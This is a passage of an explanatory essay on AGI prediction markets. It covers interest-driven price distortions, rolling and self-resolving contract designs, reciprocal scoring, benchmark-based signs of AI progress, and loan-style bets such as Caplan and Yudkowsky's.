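Between August 2025 and July 2026 the median slipped sixteen months, but the passing of time alone should have moved it to mid-2029, about ten months later than where it stood in July 2026. On this rough reading, forecasters had become more confident that the system would come soon, even though the median moved later. Forecasts on Metaculus's harder question, about the first general AI system, point the same way. Their median moved from June 2033 in late 2025 to October 2032 by July 2026. Few people had expected that system by 2026, so the passing of time ruled out hardly any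 forecast dates, and the change in opinion shows in the median.

New forecasters also joined over this period, so part of each change may come from a different crowd rather than from people changing their minds. A changing crowd would also affect a contract on a probability. But a contract on the weakly general median would have paid people who bet on delay in a year when opinion probably moved towards earlier arrival.

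### Whether yearly steps remove the discount

With short steps, nobody has to lock up money for long. But each step has its own no-trade band, and these bands can add up when each contract settles on the price of the next.

Suppose an AGI deadline is ten years away, every trader gives the event a 5 percent chance, and savings pay 4 percent. In the last year, a doubter buys NO only if YES costs more than 8.7 cents. Traders in the ninth year who expect the last contract to trade at 8.7 cents also need a 4 percent return, so they buy NO only if YES costs more than 12.2 cents. Repeating this calculation back to the first year raises the threshold to 35.8 cents, the same as for a single ten-year contract. A doubter who buys NO at 64.2 cents gets 66.7 cents a year later, a 4 percent return, and has no reason to push the price further. The commenter on *Iterative Prediction Markets* who brought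 up the die roll also anticipated this, expecting the faster-than-light market to go from 90 percent to 91, then 92, and so on up to 100.

| Ten years to the deadline, belief of 5% | YES prices that traders leave alone |
|---|---|
| One contract held to the deadline | 3.4% to 35.8% |
| Yearly contracts, each settling on the next one's price, worst case | 3.4% to 35.8% |
| The same, if traders expect the next price to be right | 4.8% to 8.7% |
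| Yearly contracts settling on an outside forecast of 5% | 4.8% to 8.7% |
| The same, with 3.5% interest on stakes | 5.0% to 5.5% |

*Savings pay 4 percent a year. No fees.*

The worst case happens only if traders expect it. If they trust the next price, the chain stays close to 5 percent, and the design doesn't determine which happens. Settling on an outside forecast such as Metaculus breaks the chain, because its forecasters lock up no money and so have no reason to shade their numbers. Each step then has only a one-year band, which interest almost eliminates.

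Shorter steps narrow the band further but raise trading costs. Entering Polymarket's AGI contract in June 2026 cost nearly a cent a share, counting half the spread and what looked like the fee. A trader who renewed her position every month at that cost would pay about ten cents a share over a year, when a YES share itself cost around 12 cents.

A 2022 comment from Manifold on Astral Codex Ten mentioned perpetual swaps (also called perpetual futures) as a possible remedy for long horizons. Regular payments between the two sides of a swap keep its price near a reference. A perpetual swap on AGI would be much like a rolling market with very short steps, and would also need a reference forecast.

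### Guessing what others will guess

John Maynard Keynes described a newspaper contest in which readers win by choosing the faces that most other readers choose, so each reader tries to guess the others' guesses instead of judging which face is prettiest. A market that settles on its own later price has the same problem. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls an ordinary market of this kind a bubble without a fundamental value.

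One market on whether replications of earlier experiments would succeed predicted 75 percent of the results correctly. The replications took much longer than planned, so the organisers paid traders on the final prices. But the traders had believed that the replications would decide their bets, so the market's accuracy doesn't show how well traders predict when they know they will be paid on prices.

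If a chain of these markets has a fixed deadline, its last contract settles on whether AGI has arrived. Traders in the first year still have to rely on every later group of traders to set prices by the chance that AGI arrives before the deadline. A chain with no deadline settles on a real outcome only if AGI arrives.

Settling on an outside forecast avoids circularity but exposes the market to that forecast's errors. Suppose a trader believes there is a 60 percent chance of AGI before 2030 but expects the reference crowd to forecast 45 percent next year. She will sell YES at 50 cents, which pushes the price away from her own estimate.

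AI forecasters seem to make errors that traders could foresee. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with eighteen months of results. Superforecasters, people with the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. *Quickly, There’s No Time*, a post from November 2026, argues that many people who shortened their timelines after a report by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, should have done so months earlier.

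If a crowd is predictably slow to raise its forecast, a contract on its later forecast should trade above its current one. The gap would be useful because it would show how far traders expect the crowd to move. But the price would still be a forecast of the crowd's opinion, and it would match the true chance of AGI only if the crowd caught up before settlement.

### The cost of moving a thin reference price

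When a contract settles on the price of a reference market, someone may spend money to move that price. Suppose the reference market uses a logarithmic market maker with b = 1,000 and its price is 30 percent, which is also the true chance. Shortly before settlement, a trader who holds NO in the rolling contract spends $405 on NO shares in the reference market, pushing its price down to 20 percent. Each of her rolling contracts then pays 10 cents more.

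If nobody reacts, the manipulator can sell the reference shares back to the market maker afterwards and lose only the fees. If others correct the price at once, her manipulation fails and her shares are worth $28 less on average than she paid. The exchange is at risk when the correction comes after settlement, because she then profits if she holds more than about 280 rolling contracts. Raising the market maker's liquidity parameter b to 10,000 increases that threshold to about 2,800. In April 2026, Manifold's question on AGI before 2029 seemed to be about as thin, in mana, as the market with the smaller b.

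The attack is easier when traders' money is locked up until the reference market settles. If that market has five years to run and pays no interest, traders who think the probability is 30 percent won't buy YES until the price drops below 24.7 cents. So if an attacker pushed the price from 30 cents to 25, they wouldn't buy even if they noticed.

An exchange could make manipulation harder by settling on the average price over several weeks, or on prices sampled at random moments, which is how Polymarket calculates its holding rewards. A forecasting site's forecast is harder to move with money, but entering forecasts there is free, so an attacker would need many accounts.

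### Self-resolving markets

The design of Srinivasan and colleagues needs no outcome and no outside forecast. Traders arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts, and enter one probability each. After each entry, the market has a small fixed chance of ending. When it ends, the last k traders receive a flat fee, and everyone else is scored against the last forecast instead of the outcome.

A trader who moves the forecast from q₀ to q₁ earns, if the final forecast is r,

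b × [ r ln(q₁/q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)) ]

This is Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule with the market's final forecast, r, in place of the outcome. If the liquidity parameter b is 1,000, a trader who raises the forecast from 30 to 40 percent earns $111 if the market ends at 60 percent and loses $66 if it ends at 20 percent. People could also trade shares through the usual market maker, and each YES share would pay r dollars at the end.

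Paying forecasters for agreeing with a later forecaster gives them a reason to lie, whether or not the later forecaster sees their reports. If he sees them, they gain by exaggerating, because the score is higher when both are confident. If he doesn't, they gain by moving their reports towards what everybody already believed. Putting enough other traders between them and the later forecaster fixes this, provided that each brings independent evidence, because that evidence outweighs any exaggeration.

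The number of later traders needed depends on what traders know. Under the paper's formula, six are enough if each trader has a single yes-or-no clue that is right 70 percent of the time, because the only possible lie is to report the opposite clue. If clues come in fine grades, so that two neighbouring ones change the odds by only 10 percent and the rarest turns up one time in ten, a small exaggeration is harder to counteract and the formula gives about 120. Polymarket's AGI market had 504 traders in June 2026, so a market of that size could set aside 120.

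Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if the others are honest. There are other equilibria, such as one where everyone repeats the starting forecast and earns nothing. The organiser's possible loss is limited if she scores everyone against one final forecast, but unlimited if she pays traders sooner, against a reference that keeps changing.

The proof assumes that traders are rational and indifferent to risk, and that they start from the same prior, the probability they would give before seeing any evidence. It also assumes that their clues are independent of each other given the true answer. These are close to the usual assumptions for prediction markets, but they fit AGI badly. People who follow AI read the same company announcements and METR charts, so fifty later traders may bring only as much independent evidence as five. Much of the disagreement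 about AGI is also about the prior. A stubborn minority that is right eventually wins in a market with a real outcome, but in a market that settles on a later forecast it loses whenever the final trader belongs to the majority.

Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that an organiser could place k trusted forecasters at the end. They describe testing the design in experiments as the most important next step.

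### Reciprocal scoring

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) test the method by dividing skilled forecasters into two teams and paying each person for coming close to the other team's median. If forecasters expect the other team to try to be accurate, their best guess at its median is their own best forecast.

But forecasters rewarded for matching each other can do just as well without careful work. In the paper's example, three people forecast how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero, or all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling, and in each case nobody gains by changing her answer alone. The careful answer is the only stable one if the others know that one of the three always does the work, and if everyone who does the work arrives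 at the same number. The second condition fails for AGI, because careful forecasters arrive at different dates.

Someone with private evidence may also leave it out of their forecast because they expect the other team not to have it. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10 percent chance of finding the same evidence, the chance that all of them miss it is about half a percent.

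In the first experiment, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities for the end of June 2021, such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. One group competed for $100 prizes based on the actual results. Another competed for the same prizes based on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of superforecasters. In a third group, the prizes went to people drawn at random. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions.

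| Group | People | Error of the central forecast | Error over the whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prizes drawn at random | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored against the results | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored against the panel | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

*Median of each group. Lower is better. On this scale the random-prize group has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.*

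On the central forecasts, the two groups with accuracy prizes did about equally well, and both beat the third group. On the whole range of forecasts, scoring against the results worked better than scoring against the panel, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about 3 percent of the time. The experiment didn't test whether two equal teams settle on honest work, because the participants were trying to match a panel of known experts. The questions also resolved within four weeks, and the panel had a track record on such short-term questions. Todd's scores suggest that the same kind of panel would be a poor target for questions about AI.

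The second experiment used two teams of a dozen experienced forecasters each. In August 2020 they estimated how thirteen American policies would change the number of COVID-19 deaths. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. Of the 19 people who answered a survey afterwards, seven said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, by about 15 percent on average.

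The two teams agreed, but their combined forecasts were too low. They expected 280,000 American deaths in 2020 and 110,000 in 2021. The United States reported just under 379,000 in 2020, and 317,000 in 2021 by late September. Reciprocal scoring would still have paid both teams well for these forecasts if they were wrong in the same direction.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock) proposes the method as a supplement to ordinary scoring for long-range questions about threats to humanity. Using it only as a supplement seems sensible for AGI too, since some nearer questions will resolve and show whether the panel's forecasts are accurate enough to serve as the standard.

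An AI forecaster could replace the panel. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but that nobody yet knows how far this success carries over to unusual ones. A fixed model would cost little to run at settlement and would have no personal ties to the traders. But every trader could run it too, and would have a reason to study its quirks.

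### AGI markets tied to later forecasts

Manifold has several small markets of this kind. One, *Will GPT-5 make Manifold think very near-term AGI is more likely?*, settles YES if the price of Manifold's most popular near-term AGI question was higher a month after OpenAI released GPT-5 than before the release. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so the answer was available by September. The market was still trading in October, at 9 percent with 45 traders. By May 2026 it had 46 traders, a price of 11 percent and a total volume of about 4,100 mana. A market on a forecast can therefore take as long to settle as any other if the person responsible does not act.

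It also uses the rise-or-fall rule, which ignores how much the probability changes, so a rise from 60 to 61 percent pays the same as one from 60 to 90 percent.

Manifold's *2025 SOTA LLM releases cause Kokotajlo to increase AGI timeline estimate?* depends on the views of the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Traders had to interpret his posts, including one saying that his group's timelines had been longer than 2027 when it published them and were now "a bit longer still". The market's creator had promised to wait until the end of 2025 in case Kokotajlo changed his mind, and to cancel the market if his comments conflicted.

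Polls are another possible reference. One Manifold market, on whether superintelligence will follow AGI within six months, relies on a monthly poll that asks users whether weak AGI exists, without defining AGI. A third of respondents said yes when the market opened, and its creator's trendline reached a majority by February 2025. A third of voters saying yes does not imply a one-third chance that weak AGI exists. If the trendline was accurate, the poll result a few months later was partly predictable.

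Other markets use Metaculus without settling on its forecast. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* took its deadline from the Metaculus median, then 18 October 2025. It drew 268 traders and 41,000 mana, and its price was 29 percent at one point, although traders who agreed with Metaculus at the outset would have put it slightly above 50. But the creator made the ruling depend on whether industry experts agreed, and one trader refused to bet because he considered them biased. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, with 23 traders, copies the Metaculus criteria but settles on the event itself. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, with seven traders, settles only after Metaculus settles its own question.

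No market that settles at Metaculus's later probability of AGI appears to have run, either on Manifold or on a real-money exchange. Manifold lets creators settle a question at a percentage, so someone could start one there. The question could ask whether AGI will arrive by a fixed deadline, then settle in a year at the average Metaculus forecast over the preceding month.

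## Markets on near-term signs of AGI

An exchange can also list a contract on a nearer event that bears on AGI, such as an AI system reaching a certain score on a test. The contract can settle within months without relying on anyone's forecast, but readers then have to estimate the chance of AGI from its price.

### What a sign adds to a forecast

Call the nearer event the sign. The chance of AGI by some deadline is

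P(AGI) = P(AGI given the sign) × P(sign) + P(AGI given no sign) × P(no sign)

Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving by a certain date if an AI passes a particular test this year, and a 20 percent chance if none does. If the market puts the chance of a pass at 40 percent, her forecast is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 32 percent. If the market then rises to 60 percent, her forecast rises to 38 percent. If her two conditional probabilities were 35 and 30 percent instead, the same rise would move her forecast only from 32 to 33 percent.

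A sign that everyone expects also provides little information, even if the two conditional probabilities are far apart. In the table, the forecast starts at 32 percent in every row.

| Kind of sign | Chance of the sign | AGI if it happens | AGI if it doesn't | Average change in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain, closely linked to AGI | 40% | 50% | 20% | 14.4 points |
| Uncertain, loosely linked | 40% | 35% | 30% | 2.4 points |
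| Nearly certain | 98% | 32.5% | 7.5% | 1.0 point |
| Dramatic but unlikely | 2% | 90% | 30.8% | 2.3 points |

If the nearly certain sign failed to appear, the forecast would fall sharply, but that happens one time in fifty. The other 49 times, the sign appears and the forecast rises by half a percentage point.

If traders can earn 4 percent a year elsewhere, the no-trade band is about 2 points wide for a contract that settles in six months and 18 points wide for one that settles in five years. In the first row, a 2-point error in the price of the contract on the sign changes the AGI forecast by only 0.6 points.

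But traders in the market on the sign earn nothing for getting the conditional probabilities right. If the forecaster should have said 60 percent instead of 50, her AGI forecast is 4 points too low, however accurate the market is. She can ask other forecasters for their estimates or look at conditional contracts. On Manifold, for example, traders put the chance that AI will nearly wipe out humanity by 2100 at 13 percent if revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030, and at 5 percent if it doesn't.

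A forecaster who uses two yes-or-no signs to predict when AGI will arrive needs four conditional probabilities, one for each combination of outcomes. Scores on different AI tests often jump together because the same new model is tested on all of them, so treating each jump as separate evidence counts the same news twice.

### What makes a good sign

A sign has to appear well before the AGI deadline to shorten the wait for a result. A judge has to be able to look up whether the sign has appeared. Developers should not be able to produce the sign without the ability it is meant to indicate, for instance by training a model on the test questions. The chance of AGI also has to depend heavily on whether the sign appears.

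Events that meet all of these conditions are hard to find. An AI that can do any remote job would be a very strong sign, but judging whether one exists would raise most of the arguments traders already have about AGI, and it might not come much sooner than AGI. A test score is easy to look up, but a model can do well on a test and still be far from AGI.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, looked for informative signs by interviewing three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely the event in each question was and how it would change their view of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The researchers scored each question by its value of information, which, like the last column of the table, depends on both the size of an update and its probability.

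Researchers compared 13 of these questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Among questions that settle by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. An interview question about growth in deep learning revenue scored 1.68 percent of the highest possible value. The popular question about Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor's bet on whether a computer will pass a Turing test scored 0.27 percent.

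These are quick guesses about small probabilities by eight people who were fairly sceptical of the danger. They also concern extinction, and a Turing test may be much more informative about AGI than about extinction. Still, people choose popular questions because the events interest them, so there is little reason to expect those questions to be the most informative about AGI.

Revenue has another advantage as a sign, which is that it has no maximum score.

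### Tests that fail before the contract settles

FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, shows how quickly a test can become too easy to measure further AI progress. The research group Epoch AI launched the hardest part, Tier 4, in July 2025, when the best AI score was about 5 percent. Fourteen months later GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). A contract on reaching 90 percent would have settled early, but anyone using the score to follow progress towards AGI would now need a different test.

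The two scores also come from different sets of problems. The original Tier 4 had 50 problems, and the corrected set Epoch published in June 2026 has 43. That update dealt with errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. Epoch had already found faults in two Tier 4 problems in January, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, and had re-graded some earlier answers. Epoch's scores can also differ from OpenAI's, perhaps because OpenAI uses more computing power or a different selection of problems.

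Contract rules often don't allow for this. Struct's *AI model scores ≥ 90% on FrontierMath Benchmark before 2027?* pays on a score "on the FrontierMath Exam" without naming a tier or version. A YES holder could cite Astra's Tier 4 score, and a NO holder could object that most of the exam is in the other tiers. Polymarket's *OpenAI GPT score on FrontierMath Benchmark by June 30?* is stricter, counting only Tier 1 to 3 scores on Epoch's leaderboard. Even so, Epoch published its corrections on June 12, eighteen days before that market's deadline.

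A score can also remain easy to look up after it has stopped being a good measure of ability. SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, was a standard measure of coding ability until February 2026, when OpenAI published an audit and argued for retiring it. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and at least 59.4 percent of the 138 audited problems had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. An exchange could still settle a contract on such a score, but the result would be weaker evidence about AI than traders had assumed when they bought.

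ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small games that come without instructions. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people could solve all of the games when the benchmark came out in March, while the best AI systems scored below 1 percent. The score depends on how many actions a player uses compared with a human baseline. Under the original rules, players got no extra credit for beating the baseline on a level. A Manifold trader finished one game in 469 actions, against a baseline of 577, but scored 76.6 percent because he did worse than the baseline on a couple of levels.

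Manifold's *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?* resolves YES if a model reaches the human baseline "as evaluated by the creators of the benchmark". While the market was open, ARC Prize, which created the benchmark, revised the baseline using tests on members of the public that it describes in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. One trader sold his NO shares because the rules had changed, and thought an AI could now score up to 115 percent.

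The score also depends on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the effect of letting a model keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the new model scored 62.7 percent on ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9 percent on one with similar features.

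Under Manifold's rule, a NO holder can cite the 62.7 percent figure. A YES holder can cite ARC Prize's statement that Astra surpasses the human baseline in action efficiency, because it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. The sign may therefore have appeared within six months, but ARC Prize, which designed the test, doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

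### Time horizons and cancelled markets

Many contracts on Manifold use METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's successes on tasks of different lengths, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. The method needs some tasks that are too long for the model, but the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR (2026). In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. It reported Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon as "at least 16 hours".

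In Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026*, traders can bet on thresholds up to 50 hours. They gave a 71 percent chance to a horizon above 16 hours and 34 percent to one above 24. A judge can't determine from a result of "at least 16 hours" whether the model passed the 18-hour threshold.

Some market creators planned for METR changing or ending its measurements. Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* allows for cancellation if METR stops publishing a comparable figure. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* switches to a new set of tasks if METR releases a clear successor of similar difficulty. Manifold's *Will an AI model reach a 3 hour time horizon* copies a Metaculus question about tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time. One trader there wrote that he would now bet on cancellation.

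The possibility that a market will be cancelled and its stakes returned can distort its price. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the best horizon passes 24 hours, and that METR would give up measuring in half of those cases because the models had outgrown its tasks, but would always publish a figure otherwise. Traders get their mana back if METR gives up, so they care only about the remaining cases. A third of those have a horizon above 24 hours, so the price would be 33 percent instead of 50, making progress look slower than traders expect.

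A test with no known answers avoids some of these failures. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. An AI passes only by submitting a proof or disproof that the program Lean can check, so nobody can leak the answers and graders have nothing to dispute. Astra scored 3 percent on a budget of $300 a problem, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. But almost everyone would score zero on this test, so an AI could do any ordinary job and still fail it.

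### How much people trade on signs

| Contract | Traders | Volume |
|---|---|---|
| **Polymarket, 2025 deadlines** | | |
| FrontierMath score of 90% | 365 | $191,000 |
| ARC-AGI-2 score of 85% | 326 | $135,000 |
| OpenAI announces AGI | 1,000 | $358,000 |
| **Polymarket, end of 2026** | | |
| FrontierMath score of 90% | 189 | $58,000 |
| OpenAI announces AGI | 504 | $78,000 |
| **Manifold** | | |
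| Best METR horizon by February 2026 | 91 | 89,000 mana |
| METR doubling time in 2026 | 63 | 41,000 mana |
| Human-level ARC-AGI-3 score in 2026 | 75 | 10,000 mana |
| AGI before 2029 | 249 | 94,000 mana |
| *AGI When?* | 1,100 | 1.1 million mana |

*The contracts with 2026 deadlines and the two Manifold AGI markets were still open at the time of these counts.*

The 2025 figures come from Struct's pages for the FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-2 contracts. In every group, the AGI contracts attracted more traders and more volume than the contracts on signs. The Polymarket contracts on signs had the same deadlines as the AGI contracts or close to them, so waiting time can't explain the difference. People seem to find AGI more interesting than a test score. In the 2026 contracts, FrontierMath bettors traded about $308 each, against $155 for AGI bettors, which may mean that a larger share of them were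 specialists.

The order books were thin as well. Struct showed $6,352 of standing offers for the 2026 FrontierMath contract, less than the AGI contract had. Orrery's *Will any OpenAI GPT model score at least 60% on the FrontierMath* showed $2,200 for a related contract. That contract's deadline had passed but it hadn't settled, and YES stood at 24 cents after falling 38 points in a week.

Kalshi has also prepared contracts on near-term signs of AGI. CFTC's *Designated Contract Market Products* (2025) records that the exchange certified one on ARC-AGI-2 scores in March 2025, leaving the score and date to be filled in by Kalshi. Metaculus forecasters don't stake money, but Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) asks them to forecast four of the signs from the interviews, and human extinction given each one.

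Bets on when a company will release a model are much more popular than bets on test scores. Struct listed $369,000 of volume on whether OpenAI would release GPT-5.6 by mid-June 2026. Such a bet settles quickly and is easy to judge, but the release date of a model that everyone expects gives almost no information about AGI.

### Whether signs move AGI prices

*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tested how much prices respond to early signs, using 293 Polymarket questions that excluded sports, crypto and weather. For each question, eight language models proposed an earlier event whose outcome should change the odds. The study then compared the question's average price in the 24 hours before the event's outcome became known with its average in the 24 hours after.

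The researchers measured price changes in bits. The average change for the best model's signs was 0.016 bits, which is a move of about 7 points at a price of 50 percent. The average was 0.007 bits, or about 5 points, at randomly chosen times, and 0.129 bits, or about 21 points, when the researchers picked the most eventful moment in hindsight. Only three of the eight models did significantly better than random times.

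So prices move on important news, but it is hard to say in advance what that news will be. Even the modest advantage of the best signs may be partly due to other events in the same 48 hours. The signs were still useful to AI forecasters, whose average squared error fell from 0.198 to 0.176 when the researchers told them how the best model's signs had turned out.

The wording of a sign can determine whether its settlement gives traders new information. One question asked whether anyone would return jewels stolen from the Louvre. Its price moved sharply when French police arrested two suspects, but barely moved when formal charges followed four days later. Contracts on AI tests can also settle on old news if they wait for an independent evaluator to confirm a score that a developer announced at launch. In Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by February 2026, per METR?*, METR had until the end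 of April to publish its figures.

Prices in that market can also be roughly compared with AGI prices. Traders at one point gave a 57 percent chance to a best horizon of 6 to 8 hours, and Manifold later showed a 92 percent chance of 8 to 16 hours. Longer horizons should move AGI forecasts earlier, but the average date in *AGI When?* moved ten years later between March and May 2026. Thin trading can move that market so far that it can't show much of a response to METR.

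The real-money prices are no more helpful. Prices on Kalshi and Polymarket implied an 11 to 15 percent chance of an OpenAI announcement in 2026 in late 2025, according to The Information, and a 12 to 15 percent chance the following spring. Five of the year's twelve months had passed by early June, so an unchanged price implies that traders had raised their estimate of the monthly chance by roughly 70 percent. Progress on AI tests may have contributed, but so may many other things.

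In May 2026, a summary on Polymarket's page for the AGI contract credited a brief spike in the price to bold remarks by Nvidia's Jensen Huang. This is the only price move that anyone has linked to a particular event. The summary also cited OpenAI's new agreement with Microsoft, which dropped payments triggered by AGI, as a reason to doubt that an announcement was near. Because the contract pays based on what OpenAI says, business terms like these may affect its price more than test scores do.

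Polymarket publishes its price histories, so someone could apply Dai and colleagues' method to the AGI contract each time Epoch, ARC Prize or METR publishes a result. September 2026 would be a poor month to test, because Astra's scores, OpenAI's claims about AGI and Huang's post all arrived together. The effect of a METR update published weeks after a model's release would be easier to separate from that of other news.

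## Bets in which the doubter pays now and the believer repays later

Someone who expects AGI to end the world or make money unimportant needs her winnings before AGI arrives. A YES share on AGI pays out too late for her, but a contract on a test score can pay out while people still have an ordinary use for money.

### What a dollar is worth after AGI

Suppose a trader gives AGI a 60 percent chance of arriving by the deadline, and thinks a dollar will do her only a tenth as much good in a world with AGI as in one without it. A YES share costs her the price p in both worlds, but pays her only in the world where money matters little. Call her probability q, and the value of a dollar after AGI, compared with a dollar without it, v. Leaving aside the wait, she buys YES only if

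p < qv / (qv + 1 − q)

| Value of a dollar after AGI (v) | Highest price she pays for YES, believing 60% |
|---|---|
| 3 | 82 cents |
| 1 | 60 cents |
| 0.5 | 43 cents |
| 0.1 | 13 cents |
| 0 | nothing |

If every trader shared her view that v is 0.1, the market would show 13 percent for an event they all thought likely. She could also buy YES hoping to sell it before AGI arrives, but her buyers would have the same doubts about the payout. The top row is for people who expect money to buy far more after AGI, for instance because they could invest early wealth in an explosively growing economy.

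A believer can bet on events that would make money more useful to her. She might bet that governments will ban new AI data centres, since she expects to live longer if they do. If she gives the ban a 20 percent chance and thinks a dollar is worth half as much to her without it, she will pay up to 33 cents for a YES share that pays a dollar if the ban happens. Such trades benefit her but make the price a worse forecast of the ban.

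### How a loan bet works

Call the doubter's payment today X and the believer's larger repayment Y, which she owes at the deadline only if the event hasn't happened.

Let R again be what a dollar invested elsewhere grows to by the deadline. The doubter gives up X, which would have grown to XR. If money would keep its value after the event, he accepts when his chance of being repaid, times Y, is larger than XR. The believer spends X now and expects to repay Y only if she turns out to be wrong. If she also counts a dollar now as equal to R dollars at the deadline, both sides gain when

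R / (1 − doubter's probability) < Y / X < R / (1 − believer's probability)

The believer who gives AGI a 60 percent chance of arriving within ten years and the doubter who gives it 20 percent could find no price for a ten-year contract without interest, but they can make a loan bet. The doubter pays $100 now, and the believer repays a larger sum in ten years if AGI has not arrived. If both can earn 4 percent a year elsewhere, the doubter wants at least $185 back, and the believer will promise up to $370. Because no money sits idle, any difference in their beliefs leaves room for a deal.

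If the event would kill everyone, the formula no longer depends on the doubter's probability. His savings would be worthless after extinction whether or not he had made the bet, so he only needs Y to be larger than XR. Even someone who thought extinction nearly certain could take the doubter's side, if he would otherwise have saved the money.

The believer has to spend the money or give it away before the deadline. If she banks it, she will have only XR when she owes the larger sum Y. If she has savings, she should spend those first, since each dollar of savings she spends costs her R dollars at the deadline, while each dollar from the bet costs her Y / X. So the loan bet mainly suits a believer who is short of cash.

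In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned for decades that AI could destroy humanity, proposed a version with instalments. If he expects the apocalypse in 2020 and someone else expects it in 2030, the other person pays him X dollars a year until 2020. If the world still exists then, Yudkowsky pays 2X dollars a year until 2030. Two people who disagree about the year of AGI could make the same bet, though the one who expects it later would have to pay all their instalments before getting anything back.

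### The bet between Caplan and Yudkowsky

In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan sent Yudkowsky $100. Under the terms published in Caplan (2017), Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that doesn't share human values ends the world before January 1, 2030.

The terms avoid arguments over what counts as AGI, because the bet depends on whether there are still biological humans on the surface of the Earth. If there are, the world hasn't ended and Caplan wins. He also wins if somebody deliberately uses an AGI under their control to end the world. If the government retires the inflation index, the two will agree on another or ask a third party. If either man dies, his heirs take over his side, but Yudkowsky's heirs only have to pay if they inherit more than $200 from him.

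Doubling in thirteen years is a return of about 5.5 percent a year after inflation. Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* describes the wager as "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%". He adds that he would have taken the same odds against the end of the world from any cause, since he couldn't collect in any of those cases, and the formula implies the same for extinction.

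*Betting on bad futures*, an earlier forum post, describes the believer's repayment as the loan plus interest and a penalty for being wrong. How much of the $200 is penalty depends on the return Yudkowsky gives up or the interest he would pay to borrow elsewhere.

| Yearly return after inflation | Loan and interest | Penalty | Chance of doom at which the believer breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 | $100 | 50% |
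| 2% | $129 | $71 | 35% |
| 4% | $167 | $33 | 17% |
| 5.5% | $200 | none | 0% |

The bet shows that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom by 2030 above 35 percent only if we assume that he discounted future money at 2 percent a year and cared only about the money. With $100 at stake, the publicity was probably worth more to him than the money. The terms required Caplan's announcement to mention that Yudkowsky strongly prefers that the world not be destroyed and that he hoped to exploit Caplan's record of winning bets.

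Caplan didn't get a bargain either. World shares returned about 5 percent a year after inflation from 1900 to 2022, and at that rate his $100 would grow to $189 with no risk of Yudkowsky failing to pay.

### Later bets on AI

Greg Colbourn, who thinks there is a high chance that AI will kill everyone soon, made a much larger loan bet in 2024. A donor to animal charities paid €10,000 to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe €20,000 plus inflation, a real interest rate of about 21 percent a year. Colbourn thought he had about an even chance of not having to repay. He also expected his investments to more than double if the world survived.

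Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, reports that Colbourn has accepted Yudkowsky's terms too. Caplan pays $250 now, and Colbourn pays him $500 plus inflation if the world hasn't ended by January 1, 2030. Caplan would then double his money in less than four years, a return of at least 19 percent a year. He says nobody else had tried to make the same bet with him since 2017. He also notes that his terms improved while AI was advancing faster than most people expected, which ought to have made believers demand better terms for themselves.

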